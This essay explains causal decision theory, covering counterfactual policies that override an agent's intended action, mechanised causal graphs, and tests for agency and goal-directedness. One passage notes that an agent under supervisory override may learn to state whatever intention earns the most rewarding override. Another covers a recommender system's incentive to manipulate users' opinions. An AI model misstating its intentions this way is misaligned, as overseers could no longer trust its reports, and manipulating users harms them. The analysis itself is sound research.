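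Crediting the recommendation avoids this mistake. When the algorithm recommends the treatment, half the patients have a 0.75 chance of doing well and half have a 0.25 chance, for an average of 0.5. When it doesn't, the average is 0.625. The comparison is fair because the algorithm's recommendation doesn't depend on who is rich, whereas the patient's behaviour does. Counting only the cases where the patient followed the recommendation gives 0.5 for both options, so it doesn't show which is better.

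Della Penna and colleagues designed algorithms that use all three ways of crediting results and learn which works best. They tested the algorithms on data from a trial of aspirin and heparin in 19,422 stroke patients, simulating 10,000 patients at a time. The best algorithm that ignored compliance saved 7.9 more patients than random assignment, and the two combined algorithms saved 8.9 and 9.2 more, though the confidence intervals overlap. The data didn't show what non-compliant patients took, so the researchers assumed in the aspirin trial that they took the opposite treatment. Always crediting the treatment taken did even better than the combined algorithms, but nobody could have known beforehand that this trial wasn't like the one with rich and poor patients.

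### A casino that exploits its customers' inclinations

In all these cases, the algorithm learned what the patient did only afterwards. Knowing beforehand what someone is inclined to do can be much more useful. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), show this with a casino that has two slot machines, M1 and M2. Two things influence which machine a gambler is inclined to play: whether he is drunk and whether a machine is blinking. Each is true half the time, independently of the other, and the gamblers don't realize that either affects them. The casino does realize it. Its machines detect whether a gambler is drunk and adjust the chance of winning, as follows:

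| Gambler | Blinking? | Inclined to play | Chance of winning on that machine | Chance of winning on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | no | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | yes | M2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Drunk | no | M2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Drunk | yes | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The law requires machines to pay out at least 30 percent of the time. Inspectors recruit gamblers from the casino floor, send each to one of two machines at random, and find that both machines pay out 30 percent of the time. But when gamblers choose their own machines, they win only 15 percent of the time on either one.

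Neither figure favours one machine over the other, but together they reveal a better way to play. Let I be the machine a gambler is inclined to play, and let W(M2) be 1 if he would win by playing M2 and 0 if he would lose. The inspectors' result for M2 is an average over gamblers with each inclination:

E[W(M2)] = P(I = M1) × E[W(M2) | I = M1] + P(I = M2) × E[W(M2) | I = M2]

The left side is 0.30. Half the gamblers have each inclination, so both probabilities are 0.5. The last term concerns gamblers who are inclined to play M2 and do so. These are the people the observer watched at M2, and they win 15 percent of the time. So

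0.30 = 0.5 × E[W(M2) | I = M1] + 0.5 × 0.15,

which gives E[W(M2) | I = M1] = 0.45. The same calculation for M1 also gives 0.45. A gambler who always plays the machine he was not inclined to play wins 45 percent of the time, three times as often as one who follows his inclination.

The table confirms this, since the last column averages 0.45. Nobody could do better, even by knowing who was drunk and what was blinking, because in every row the better machine is the one the gambler isn't inclined to play. A gambler inclined to play M1 is either sober with no machine blinking or drunk with one blinking. He can't tell which from his inclination, but in both situations he should play M2.

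### Choosing an action given the intended action

The usual rule is to choose the action a with the highest E[W(a)], the average result of making everyone do a. In the casino, both machines score 0.30 by this rule. Bareinboim and colleagues proposed the regret decision criterion, which instead picks the a with the highest E[W(a) | I = i], where i is the action the agent was about to take. In their 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning, they call it the counterfactual decision criterion, and they call a rule that turns intended actions into executed ones a counterfactual policy.

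The question is counterfactual because it concerns how an agent about to do one thing would fare if it did another. An ordinary randomized trial can't answer this question, because it assigns actions regardless of what people were inclined to do and doesn't record their inclinations. Its result for each machine is the average of 0.15 and 0.45, and running the trial for longer only makes the estimate of that average more precise.

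To fix this, the experimenter can ask each gambler which machine he is about to play, write down his answer and only then toss the coin. She can then compare the machines separately for each inclination. With only two actions, she can also calculate these results by subtraction, as above, if she has both kinds of data. With three or more, each equation has several unknowns, so in general she has to record the inclinations.

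The rule can also favour following the inclination, as in the tool-call example, where the operator can see what her agent did but not what kind of request it had. A randomized trial would lead her to make the agent always call, for a utility of 0.8. But the agent intends to call only when the request needs a lookup, so the best rule given its intended action is to let it proceed, which yields 0.92.

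In both examples, the intended action is informative because it shares a hidden cause with the outcome. For the operator the hidden cause is the kind of request, and for the gambler it is the combination of drink and blinking lights. Without such a cause, the intended action is independent of what each action would bring about, and the new rule does exactly as well as the old one. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best counterfactual policy is never worse than the best policy that ignores the intended action. In the casino, the gap between the two is 0.15 per play. It would be 0.5 if gamblers always lost by following their inclinations and always won by going against them.

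The 2015 paper also tested the rule in simulations of 1,000 plays, each repeated 1,000 times. It used Thompson sampling, an algorithm that tries each option about as often as it seems likely to be the best. The standard version fell about 150 wins per 1,000 plays short of a player who knew the hidden facts. A version that treated the inclination as one more observation fell about 11 short, and a version that also started with the data on ordinary gamblers fell about 1 short. Most of the improvement therefore came from taking the inclination into account.

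The calculation is nearly the same as for an ordinary bandit problem with an extra observation. One of the 2026 algorithms, for example, runs a separate copy of a standard method for each intended action. But Bareinboim and colleagues argue that an intended action isn't like other observations. The weather can be observed whatever the agent does, while an intended action exists only if the agent goes through its usual process of choosing. An experimenter who replaces that process with a coin toss from the start has no intended action to record.

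### What the rule needs

Above all, someone must be able to read the inclination before the agent acts. Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, illustrates this with a steering wheel containing a computer that senses which way the driver is turning and decides which way the car will go. Skalnes assumes that the computer senses the driver's choice accurately and that the road doesn't change before the computer acts. A program placed between an AI agent and its tools is well placed to sense the agent's choice accurately, because it can read the agent's call before anything executes it.

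The gambler can tolerate some errors in the reading. Suppose a device in the casino randomly misreads the gambler's inclination with probability e. A gambler who plays against the reading then wins with probability 0.45(1 − e) + 0.15e, or 0.45 − 0.3e. This is better than choosing by coin toss as long as the device is right more than half the time.

The gambler also has to read his inclination at the right moment. An agent may change its mind several times while deliberating, and Bareinboim and colleagues count only its last choice before acting. But a gambler who knows the rule could apply it while still making up his mind. He leans towards M1, so he settles on M2, and if he treats M2 as his new inclination, he has to switch back to M1. He avoids this by applying the rule only once, to the choice he would have made without it. That choice is then an inclination, and his decision is the state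 in which he settles on the other machine.

Reading the inclination must not change it, either. A shop manager who learns that a computer reverses all his orders may start to enter the opposite of what he wants. Reversing his entries will then make things worse. The same could happen with an AI agent that keeps learning while a supervisor overrides it. If its algorithm adapts to modifications, as evolution strategies do, the agent may learn to state whatever intention leads to the most rewarding override.

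Finally, someone must be able and allowed to override the inclination. Della Penna and colleagues object that in medicine it is often impossible or unethical to overrule a patient or doctor. Their method doesn't require overruling anyone, but it can use what a patient does only after making the recommendation.

### Sequences of choices

The 2026 treatment extends the rule to Markov decision processes in which a hidden factor at each step can affect the intended action, the reward and the next state. A counterfactual policy then has a decision rule for each step, which takes the current state and the intended action and returns the action to execute. To find the best such policy, Bareinboim and colleagues treat the pair (state, intended action) as the state. This turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve.

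One of their examples is a system that manages a shop's stock. At each step the manager intends either to reorder or not to, and the system sees this intention and the stock level before it decides. The expected reward at each step is 0.9 if the system does the opposite of what the manager intends and 0.1 if it does what he intends, so the best policy is always to do the opposite. In simulations with ten steps per run, a standard algorithm that ignored the intentions kept falling short of the best policy by about the same amount per run, whereas one that used them fell short by less and less.

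The method assumes that the hidden factors at different steps are independent. A gambler who is drunk on one play is probably still drunk on the next, so his earlier inclinations would still be informative, and the current state and inclination would no longer be enough.

Sequences of choices also make it harder to say what would have happened without any override. Skalnes considers a driver who first signals and then turns the wheel, with a computer that can change both. Once the computer has changed the signal, it observes how the driver turns the wheel after that change, but not how he would have turned it if left alone. It can still learn how well its own policy works. But counting cases is not enough to find the effect of reversing both choices on drivers who would have made a particular pair of choices without any override. Skalnes leaves open how to estimate that effect.

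A system that relies on people's intentions needs those people to be involved, which Bareinboim and colleagues describe as a trade-off between autonomy and performance. They propose policies under which the system chooses in each state whether to consult the human, up to a fixed limit. For example, a self-driving car might ask for the driver's input for no more than 10 percent of the driving time.

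### Two ways to split the node

A graph with one node for the action can't show both the machine a gambler was inclined to play and the different machine he ends up playing. Statisticians have two notations that split the node to show both.

Thomas Richardson and James Robins introduced single-world intervention graphs in 2013. To draw the intervention do(play M2), they split the action node into two halves. One half, the machine the gambler would have played if left alone, keeps the arrows from the node's causes. The other half, the fixed value M2, keeps the arrows to the node's effects. No arrow joins the two halves. They relabel the outcome W(M2) to show that it is the outcome under this intervention. The graphs are called "single-world" because each one shows the outcomes of only one intervention, so M1 needs its own graph.

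In the casino's graph, drink and blinking lights have arrows to the gambler's inclination and to W(M2). The graph therefore shows that the inclination and W(M2) have common causes, so one may be evidence about the other. If the machines paid out at the same rate regardless of who played them, the arrows to W(M2) would be missing, and the inclination would not be evidence about W(M2).

Philip Dawid keeps the action as a whole node and adds an "intention-to-treat" variable for what the person would do if left alone. The action has this variable and the intervention box from his earlier diagrams as its parents. When the box is idle, the action equals the intention. When the box is set to M2, the action is M2 whatever the intention was. (In clinical trials, "intention to treat" usually means something else, namely comparing patients by the treatment they were assigned, as when an algorithm credits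 the recommendation.)

The two notations give the same answer for the casino. For a gambler inclined to play M1 who instead plays M2, the expected result is E[W(M2) | I = M1] in Richardson and Robins's notation and E[W | I = M1, box set to M2] in Dawid's, and both equal 0.45. Richardson and Robins's graphs include outcomes under interventions that may never take place. Dawid avoids such outcomes and uses a single graph for both the gamblers who play as they please and those whom the inspectors send to a machine. To connect the two groups, he has to assume that gamblers with the same inclination, playing the same machine, have the same chance of winning whether they chose the machine or were sent to it. In Richardson and Robins's notation, this follows from the definition of W(M2) as what would happen if the gambler played M2, however he came to play it.

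In their basic forms, both notations describe interventions that ignore the intended action. A counterfactual policy needs one more arrow, from the intended action to the executed one. Bareinboim and colleagues draw this arrow, so the hidden factors affect the intended action, the intended action affects the executed action, and the executed action affects the reward. Skalnes gives a procedure for splitting several action nodes in this way, from the earliest to the latest.

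The extra arrow doesn't show who does the overriding. If the gambler overrides himself, the intended action is an inclination that comes before his decision. If the computer in the steering wheel overrides the driver, the intended action is the driver's decision, and the computer then makes a second decision. The graph and the numbers can be the same in both cases, so the modeller has to say which nodes are decisions and who makes them.

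## What causes a decision, and what makes a variable a decision at all?

A decision has two kinds of cause. The tool-calling agent calls its tool on a particular request because that request needs a lookup. It follows the rule of calling the tool on such requests because calls use few resources and give the right answer. An ordinary causal graph shows what the agent sees on each occasion but leaves out what shaped the rule. Adding the causes of the rule lets us predict how the agent will behave when its circumstances change. It also lets us test by experiment whether a node is a decision, so the modeller doesn't have to declare it one.

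### A node for every rule

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, give every variable in a causal graph an extra parent, a mechanism node, which stands for the rule or probability distribution that produces the variable's value. They call the original variables object-level variables. In the tool-call example, the new nodes are:

- M_L, how often requests need a lookup;
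- M_D, the agent's decision rule;
- M_R, how the reply depends on the request and on what the agent does;
- M_U, how much a right answer is worth and how much a call costs.

The value of D on a given request is "call" or "answer". The value of M_D is a whole rule, such as "call only when needed".

Arrows can also run from one mechanism node to another. M_U has an arrow into M_D because an agent that knows what calls cost will take the cost into account when it settles on a rule. Although U is downstream of D, this arrow doesn't run backwards in time, because the cost of a call is a standing fact that the agent can know before any request arrives.

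Some mechanisms make no difference to the best decision rule. Hammond and colleagues build on a graphical check that Daphne Koller and Brian Milch devised for games. Suppose we already know what the agent observes and what it does. A variable's mechanism matters to the rule only if changing it could still change the utility we expect to follow. M_R and M_U meet this condition. M_L doesn't, because the agent sees whether each request needs a lookup, and how often such requests come has no bearing on how to handle this one. (This assumes that the agent would respond well even to kinds of request that never arrive.)

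If we remove the information link from L to D, the agent's best policy starts to depend on M_L. An agent that can't see the request has to rely on how often requests need a lookup, so it does best to always call when 40 percent of them do and always answer when only 10 percent do.

Causal modellers usually assume that there are no arrows between mechanisms. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of altitude and air temperature. The physical law relating temperature to altitude is the same in high countries and low ones. A decision rule, by contrast, can change when the consequences of the choice change.

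### Changes the agent knows about and changes it doesn't

Suppose the cost of a call rises from 0.2 to 1.2. A call then yields 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 on every request. The effect on the agent's results depends on whether the agent learns of the increase.

If the agent knows about the new penalty, it reconsiders its rule. When a request needs a lookup, calling yields −0.2 and a wrong answer yields 0, so the agent answers. On any other request, calling still yields −0.2 and answering yields 1, so it answers again. Its expected utility is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

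If the agent doesn't know, it keeps calling whenever a request needs a lookup. Its expected utility is 0.4 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.52.

| Cost of a call | Does the agent know? | Its rule | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | yes | call only when needed | 0.92 |
| 1.2 | yes | always answer | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | no | call only when needed | 0.52 |

Hammond and colleagues distinguish pre-policy interventions, which the agent can adapt to, from post-policy interventions, which it can't. In the graph, the known price rise is an intervention on M_U, which affects U and also affects M_D through the arrow between the mechanisms. The hidden price rise replaces the equation for U but leaves M_U unchanged, so the agent's rule stays the same.

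The distinction between pre-policy and post-policy interventions depends on what the agent knows when it settles its rule, although the names suggest timing. If the price rises on Monday and the agent settles its rule on Tuesday without having heard, the intervention is still post-policy and the result is still 0.52. A price rise that takes effect next month is pre-policy if the agent already knows about it and can plan for it.

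Knowing about the new price is worth 0.08 to the agent. If the price had risen only to 0.9, knowing would have been worth nothing. A call would still yield 0.1 on a request that needs a lookup, which is better than 0, so the agent would keep its rule and average 0.64 whether or not it knew. It stops calling only when the price passes 1. The arrow from M_U to M_D therefore means that some change in the payoffs would alter the rule, and an experimenter who tries only small changes may not find one that does.

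### Changes that only some agents know about

When there is only one agent, forcing it to take an action has the same effect as giving it the rule of always taking that action. The effects can differ when another agent responds to the rule. Hammond and colleagues show this with a job market in which half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm's hiring program receives only the worker's education as input. A worker gains 5 from getting a job, but a hard worker loses 1 by going to university and a lazy one loses 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one.

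The worker's and the firm's best rules depend on each other, so their mechanism nodes have arrows in both directions. Such a loop can have more than one solution. In one, every worker goes to university and the firm hires graduates. In another, no worker goes, and the firm hires people without degrees and would reject any graduate.

Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge, which lowers her payoff by 1.5 on average. Her expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 if the firm's rule is to hire graduates, and −1.5 if its rule is to reject them. Now suppose the firm learns, before it settles its rule, that every worker has to go. It can then no longer use a degree to tell who works hard. Hiring everyone earns it 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 per worker on average and rejecting everyone earns −0.5, so it hires everyone. The worker is then sure to get the job, and her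 expected payoff is 3.5.

Some agents may know about a change while others don't. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) extend the framework to cover this in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*. They prove that any intervention in a game can be broken down into four types of operation: setting an object-level variable, setting a mechanism node, adding an object-level variable and removing one. The operations happen in stages, and later stages may undo earlier ones. Each agent chooses its policy at the stage that matches what it knows. Pre-policy and post-policy interventions are the special cases in which an agent knows about all of the operations or none of them, respectively.

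In one of their example games, a leader chooses T or B and a follower chooses L or R. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects T and plays L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader first commits to B and the follower knows it, the follower plays R and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to B in secret, the follower still plays L, and by the table the leader gets only 1. (Mishra and colleagues put this payoff at 2, which is what T would have earned.) Like the decision to drink the toxin, the commitment benefits the one who makes it only because someone else can detect it. Graphs with mechanism nodes, called mechanised graphs, can also help compare theories of rational choice that disagree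 about whether an agent should think of itself as choosing D or M_D.

### A test for decisions

So far, we have assumed that D is a decision. Kenton and colleagues propose a way to check this. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its resulting position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75. Otherwise, the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

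If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3, so it should choose right. If the experimenter lowers q to 0.1, the cheese is usually on the left, the probabilities swap, and the mouse should choose left. If she keeps q at 0.9 and lowers p to 0.25, the mouse usually slips to the side it didn't choose, so it should again choose left, to end up on the right. If she makes both changes, it should choose right. A mouse that learns about these changes and responds to them like this is choosing its direction for the sake of the cheese.

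A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use this example to criticize an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which counts a system as an agent if describing its goal is a good way to compress a description of its behaviour. That definition considers only what the system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent. It also has trouble with simple agents like the mouse, because the description of a choice between left and right is already too short to compress.

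### From experiments to labelled nodes

Kenton and colleagues turn their definition into a procedure for labelling the nodes of a graph. The experimenter starts with a list of variables and must be able to measure and set each variable and its mechanism. In the mouse example, she sets a mechanism by making a change that lasts over many trials, so the mouse can learn about it. She measures the mouse's rule by watching what it does once it has finished learning. An object-level intervention changes a single later trial, too late for the mouse to adapt.

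She first finds the arrows by testing whether each variable, including the mechanisms, directly affects each of the others. In each test, she varies one variable, holds all but the second fixed, and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. For the mouse, this gives the arrows D → X → U, an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, and arrows from M_X and M_U to M_D.

The arrows into M_D show that the mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but not which of them it cares about for its own sake. To find out, the experimenter looks for what Kenton and colleagues call terminal arrows. An arrow from M_W to M_V is terminal if:

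- M_V still responds to M_W after she stops W from affecting anything else;
- M_V no longer responds to M_W after she stops V from affecting anything else.

The arrow from M_U to M_D is terminal because U doesn't affect any other variable. The mouse would have no reason to respond to where the cheese is if its choice had no effect on its position. The arrow from M_X to M_D isn't terminal, because the mouse would stop responding to the ice if its position made no difference to whether it got the cheese.

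The procedure labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism, and a chance variable otherwise. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the example, the procedure labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable.

The tool-calling agent passes the same test. It changes its rule when the penalty for a call rises to 1.2, and it would have no reason to do so if its choices had no effects. So D is a decision and U is a utility. The agent would also stop calling if the tool started returning wrong answers, which gives an arrow from M_R to M_D. But it would not respond to the wrong answers if its utility no longer depended on the reply, so R is a chance variable.

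The test also helps with the computer in the steering wheel that reverses the driver's choices. If the computer would stop reversing them once this began to make journeys worse, its output is also a decision. If it is just a pair of crossed wires, the driver makes the only decision.

### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure labels every node correctly under five assumptions:

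- Each agent has at least one decision that affects one of its own utilities, its decisions and utilities form a single connected group, and no two agents share a utility.
- Every agent chooses as well as possible in every situation, whatever the experimenter has changed.
- An agent that is indifferent between several rules picks among them in a fixed order.
- Terminal arrows enter the mechanisms of decisions only.
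- The experimenter can make each variable depend on its parents in any way she likes.

The proof that the procedure finds every decision starts with a decision D that affects a utility U. The experimenter can make each variable on the path from D to U copy the one before it, so that U is 1 when D is 1. The agent then chooses 1. If she reverses the last step, so that U is 1 when D is 0, the agent chooses 0. Its decision rule, M_D, has therefore responded to M_U. If she cuts D off from everything downstream, all rules are equally good, and the agent keeps the same one whatever she does to M_U. The arrow from M_U to M_D is therefore terminal.

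The fourth assumption nearly restates the definition, since it rules out anything that adapts to its consequences without being a decision. The theorem therefore shows that experiments can identify the variables that adapt to their consequences. Whether we should call these variables decisions depends on how well the definition handles particular cases.

Kenton and colleagues also show how the procedure goes wrong when their first assumption fails. If a robot assistant and the person it helps share a utility, the procedure treats them as one agent. It also misses an agent whose choice affects its own utility only because someone else adapts to its decision rule, and labels that choice a chance variable.

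The assumption that agents choose as well as possible also matters, because real learning algorithms can violate it. Suppose a filter ignores the tool-calling agent's choices and tosses a coin to decide whether to issue a call, and the agent learns by Q-learning from records of the executed actions. It learns that calling yields 0.8 on requests that need a lookup, so it chooses to call, although its choice has no effect. If the cost rises to 1.2, it learns that calling yields −0.2 and chooses to answer. Its rule still responds to M_U although its choice affects nothing, so the arrow is not terminal. Applied literally, the procedure therefore does not classify D as a decision.

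D would pass if the records contained the agent's choices instead of the executed actions, because both choices would then seem equally good and the agent would have no reason to change its rule. So whether this learner makes decisions, by the procedure's standard, depends on whether the designer records its choices or the executed actions.

### Thermostats and trained policies

A thermostat turns on a heater when the room gets cold. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn it on in a cold room and make the room colder. It doesn't adapt, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

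They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so they count the training process as an agent. A policy that nobody retrains generally isn't an agent, because it keeps following the same rule when the effects of its actions change.

Other definitions of an agent are broader. According to *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook sorts agents into five kinds of increasing sophistication. The simplest kind follows fixed rules for responding to what it currently senses, and a thermostat is a standard example.

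Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. They accept results that may make the test seem too broad when it includes the design process. For example, a plug that an engineer has cut to fit a pipe would pass the test together with the engineer, while a rock of the same shape would fail, although both do the same thing in the pipe.

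This answer works well for explaining why the plug fits, but to predict what a system will do next, we have to know which parts of the process are still running. Suppose calls become more expensive after a developer has deployed a tool-calling agent. The agent's expected utility will be 0.6 if she retrains it at the new price, and 0.52 if she leaves it alone and it can't learn of the change. Both predictions are correct, but for different systems, so anyone who applies the test has to say what may change between the intervention and the measured behaviour.

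A language model makes this harder because it can adapt without retraining. Kenton and colleagues say that people reliably pass their test, partly because it is easy to tell a person that the consequences of an action have changed. An operator can tell a language model too, by adding a sentence about the new price to its instructions. If the model then stops calling, it has adapted much as a person would.

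One such response is weak evidence, since the model may have learned to avoid any tool that its instructions describe as expensive. The operator could check by also telling it that wrong answers now carry a penalty of 2. On a request that needs a lookup, calling the tool then yields −0.2 and answering without it yields −2, so a model whose choice depends on the consequences should go back to calling. A failure to respond is also hard to interpret, because the model may have missed the new price, or the price may be too low to justify a different rule.

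Existing experiments on language-model agents often change something other than the effects of the agent's actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for instance, reports changes to a model's reasoning text and internal activations.

### Which variables are in the model?

The modeller can also describe the model that reads about the new price by adding the notice to the graph as something the agent observes, with an information link to D. The model's rule then maps each combination of request and notice to an action. This rule stays the same when the notice changes, so behaviour that was a change of rule in the graph without the notice becomes an ordinary response to an observation.

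Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. They illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
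| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

They argue that all three answers are reasonable. In the first model, the thermometer's mechanism is the way a manufacturer turns a blueprint into an instrument, which doesn't depend on what the instrument is for. In the second, the mechanism covers everything that led to this kind of thermometer, including the designer's choice. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more broadly that whether any system is an agent depends on a frame of reference, such as where we draw the system's boundary and what we take its goal to be.

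The same thing happens when a modeller draws the action but not the decision. If the tool-call graph has separate nodes for the decision D and the action A, the agent's rule for D adapts to the cost of a call, while the equation A = D stays the same. The procedure then labels D a decision and A a chance variable. If the graph omits D, the mechanism of A includes the agent's rule, so the procedure labels A a decision. The procedure therefore can't detect when a single node represents both a decision and an action.

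Leaving out an arrow between mechanisms can make an unsafe system look safe. Everitt, Carey and colleagues considered a system that recommends content to maximize clicks. To stop it from manipulating its users' opinions, they proposed having it maximize the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. They concluded that this system has no incentive to change users' opinions, because in their graph, users' later opinions don't affect the predicted clicks.

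Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the predictions come from. If the developers fit them to data on how past users reacted to recommendations, then a change in how recommendations influence people would change the predictions and therefore the system's rule, so the system would be adapting to its influence on people. The original graph is the same whether or not the predictions are fitted to such data, and only the mechanised graph shows the difference. They conclude that analyses of incentives based on ordinary graphs are reliable only when only decisions have mechanisms with arrows into them.

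### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues' method requires someone to label the mechanisms by hand and gives only a yes-or-no answer. They propose a score instead. To calculate it, they model an agent that favours options with higher utility but sometimes makes mistakes, and adjust how strongly it favours the better options until the model predicts the real system's choices as well as possible. The score is the average log probability the model gives to those choices, minus the average for random guessing.

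In one example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction assigns the mouse's choice an average log probability of −0.50, and random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

This score measures how well a goal predicts what a system does in one environment, so a fixed rule that suits that environment can get the maximum score. The tool-calling agent scores 0.69 at the original price, whether or not it would adapt to a new one. To find out, we can raise the price to 1.2 and recalculate the score with the new utilities. An agent that switches to answering every request scores 0.69 again. One that still calls the tool when a request needs a lookup scores only about 0.28, because calling no longer serves the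 goal we attributed to it.

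## Can an agent predict its own decision while it is making it?

An engineer who has watched the tool-calling agent for a month can estimate how likely it is to call its tool on the next request. She treats the call as an effect of the request and the agent's rule. While the agent is choosing between calling the tool and answering, it treats both options as open. Philosophers disagree about whether it could at the same time estimate how likely it is to call the tool. A program that can reason about its own source code can choose badly if it makes the wrong kind of prediction about itself.

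Pearl (2013), in *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, a chapter of his book *Causality*, has a word for each point of view. An "act" is what an observer sees, the effect of someone's beliefs, character and surroundings. An "action" is an option that someone is still considering. Observers can predict an act and learn from it what the actor knew or wanted. Nobody can do either with an action, because it is still undecided, and once the agent carries it out it becomes an act. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote Pearl's remark that actions "change the probabilities that acts normally obey". (Most philosophers in this debate use "act" for both.)

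Like a prediction, a decision gives an agent a belief about what it will do, but on different grounds. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a hypothetical volunteer with a brain chip that lets neuroscientists control her thoughts and behaviour. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. She has good evidence that she will go for a walk, but she hasn't decided to go.

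### Leaving the agent's forecast out of its model

Spohn finds two principles in most of decision theory. The first, "no probabilities for acts", is that an agent's model of its choice contains no probabilities for the actions it is choosing among. The second, "acts are exogenous", is that these actions have no causes in the model, so no arrow enters them.

The principle about causes follows from the one about probabilities. An arrow from L (whether the request needs a lookup) to D (what the agent does) means that the probability of D depends on L, so the model needs one probability of calling for requests that need a lookup and another for requests that don't. A model without probabilities for D can't contain these, so the arrow has nothing to represent. The model still has probabilities for everything else, with one set for calling and another for answering.

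Spohn and Pearl get these probabilities from an observer's model by a procedure called truncation. The observer's probability for a complete run is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(L, D, R) = P(L) × P(D | L) × P(R | L, D),

where R is whether the reply is right. To find out what answering would bring, the agent deletes the arrow into D together with its factor, P(D | L), and sets D to "answer" in the rest:

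P_answer(L, R) = P(L) × P(R | L, D = answer).

For an agent that has to choose before it sees the request, this gives a right reply with probability 0.6, which is the figure for do(D = answer). Conditioning would give 1. The agent should use 0.6 because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of one.

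The deleted factor, P(D | L), is the observer's forecast of what the agent will do. The agent can therefore work out the effects of answering without forecasting its own choice. This does not settle whether the agent can also have such a forecast.

### Betting on one's own action

The philosopher Isaac Levi claims that "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of this claim. On the weak version, an agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1 while it is choosing, and on the strong version it gives them no probabilities at all. Levi applies the claim only to the present choice and allows an agent to predict its choices at other times.

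Spohn and Levi both defended the strong version with arguments about bets. Suppose a bet costs C and pays S if won, and someone is equally willing to buy or sell it. Her betting rate is then C/S, which many theorists equate with her probability of winning. For example, if she is equally willing to buy or sell, for 90, a bet that pays 200 if it rains, then on this view her probability of rain is 0.45.

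Spohn's argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, is that an agent has no such rate for its own actions. Suppose the tool-calling agent sees an easy request, so answering is worth 1 and calling is worth 0.8. Someone offers it a bet that it will call:

- If the bet costs 0.5 and pays 0.75, winning it adds 0.25 to the value of calling, which rises to 1.05. The agent should take the bet and call.
- If the bet costs 0.2 and pays 0.3, winning it adds only 0.1, and calling is worth 0.9. The agent should refuse the bet and answer.

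The agent accepts one bet and refuses the other, although the ratio of price to payout is two thirds in both cases. Only the size of the gain matters, so the agent has no betting rate for calling. If probabilities are betting rates, it also has no probability for calling.

Rabinowicz objects that the agent should take the bet only if it is sure that it will then call. An agent can bet that it will call without having decided to call, so if it doubts its own rationality, it might fear that it would take the bet, answer anyway and lose 0.5. The argument therefore assumes that the agent is certain what it will do, and even the weak version rules out that certainty.

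Rabinowicz then repairs the argument by assuming only that the agent thinks the offer makes a call more likely. The bet then changes the probability it is meant to measure. But the repaired argument seems to rule out predictions of next week's actions too, since a bet today on next week's call would give the agent a reason to make the call. We could avoid this by imagining that the agent forgets the bet as soon as it makes it, but this doesn't help with a present choice, because an agent that bets and chooses at the same moment has no time to forget. Rabinowicz therefore accepts that agents have no betting rates for their present options, but he concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates.

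Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could in principle reveal such a probability. The agent agrees either to buy or to sell, at a fixed price C, a bet that pays S if the agent calls. It has no idea which the other party will choose. Buying would give it a reason to call and selling a reason not to, so the agreement alone doesn't favor either choice. If its probability of calling is p, buying is worth pS − C on average and selling is worth C − pS. One of these is negative unless C = pS, so an agent that judges the agreement by its worse side will accept only if C/S equals p. He admits that agents hardly ever know so little about what the other party wants.

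### Levi's argument

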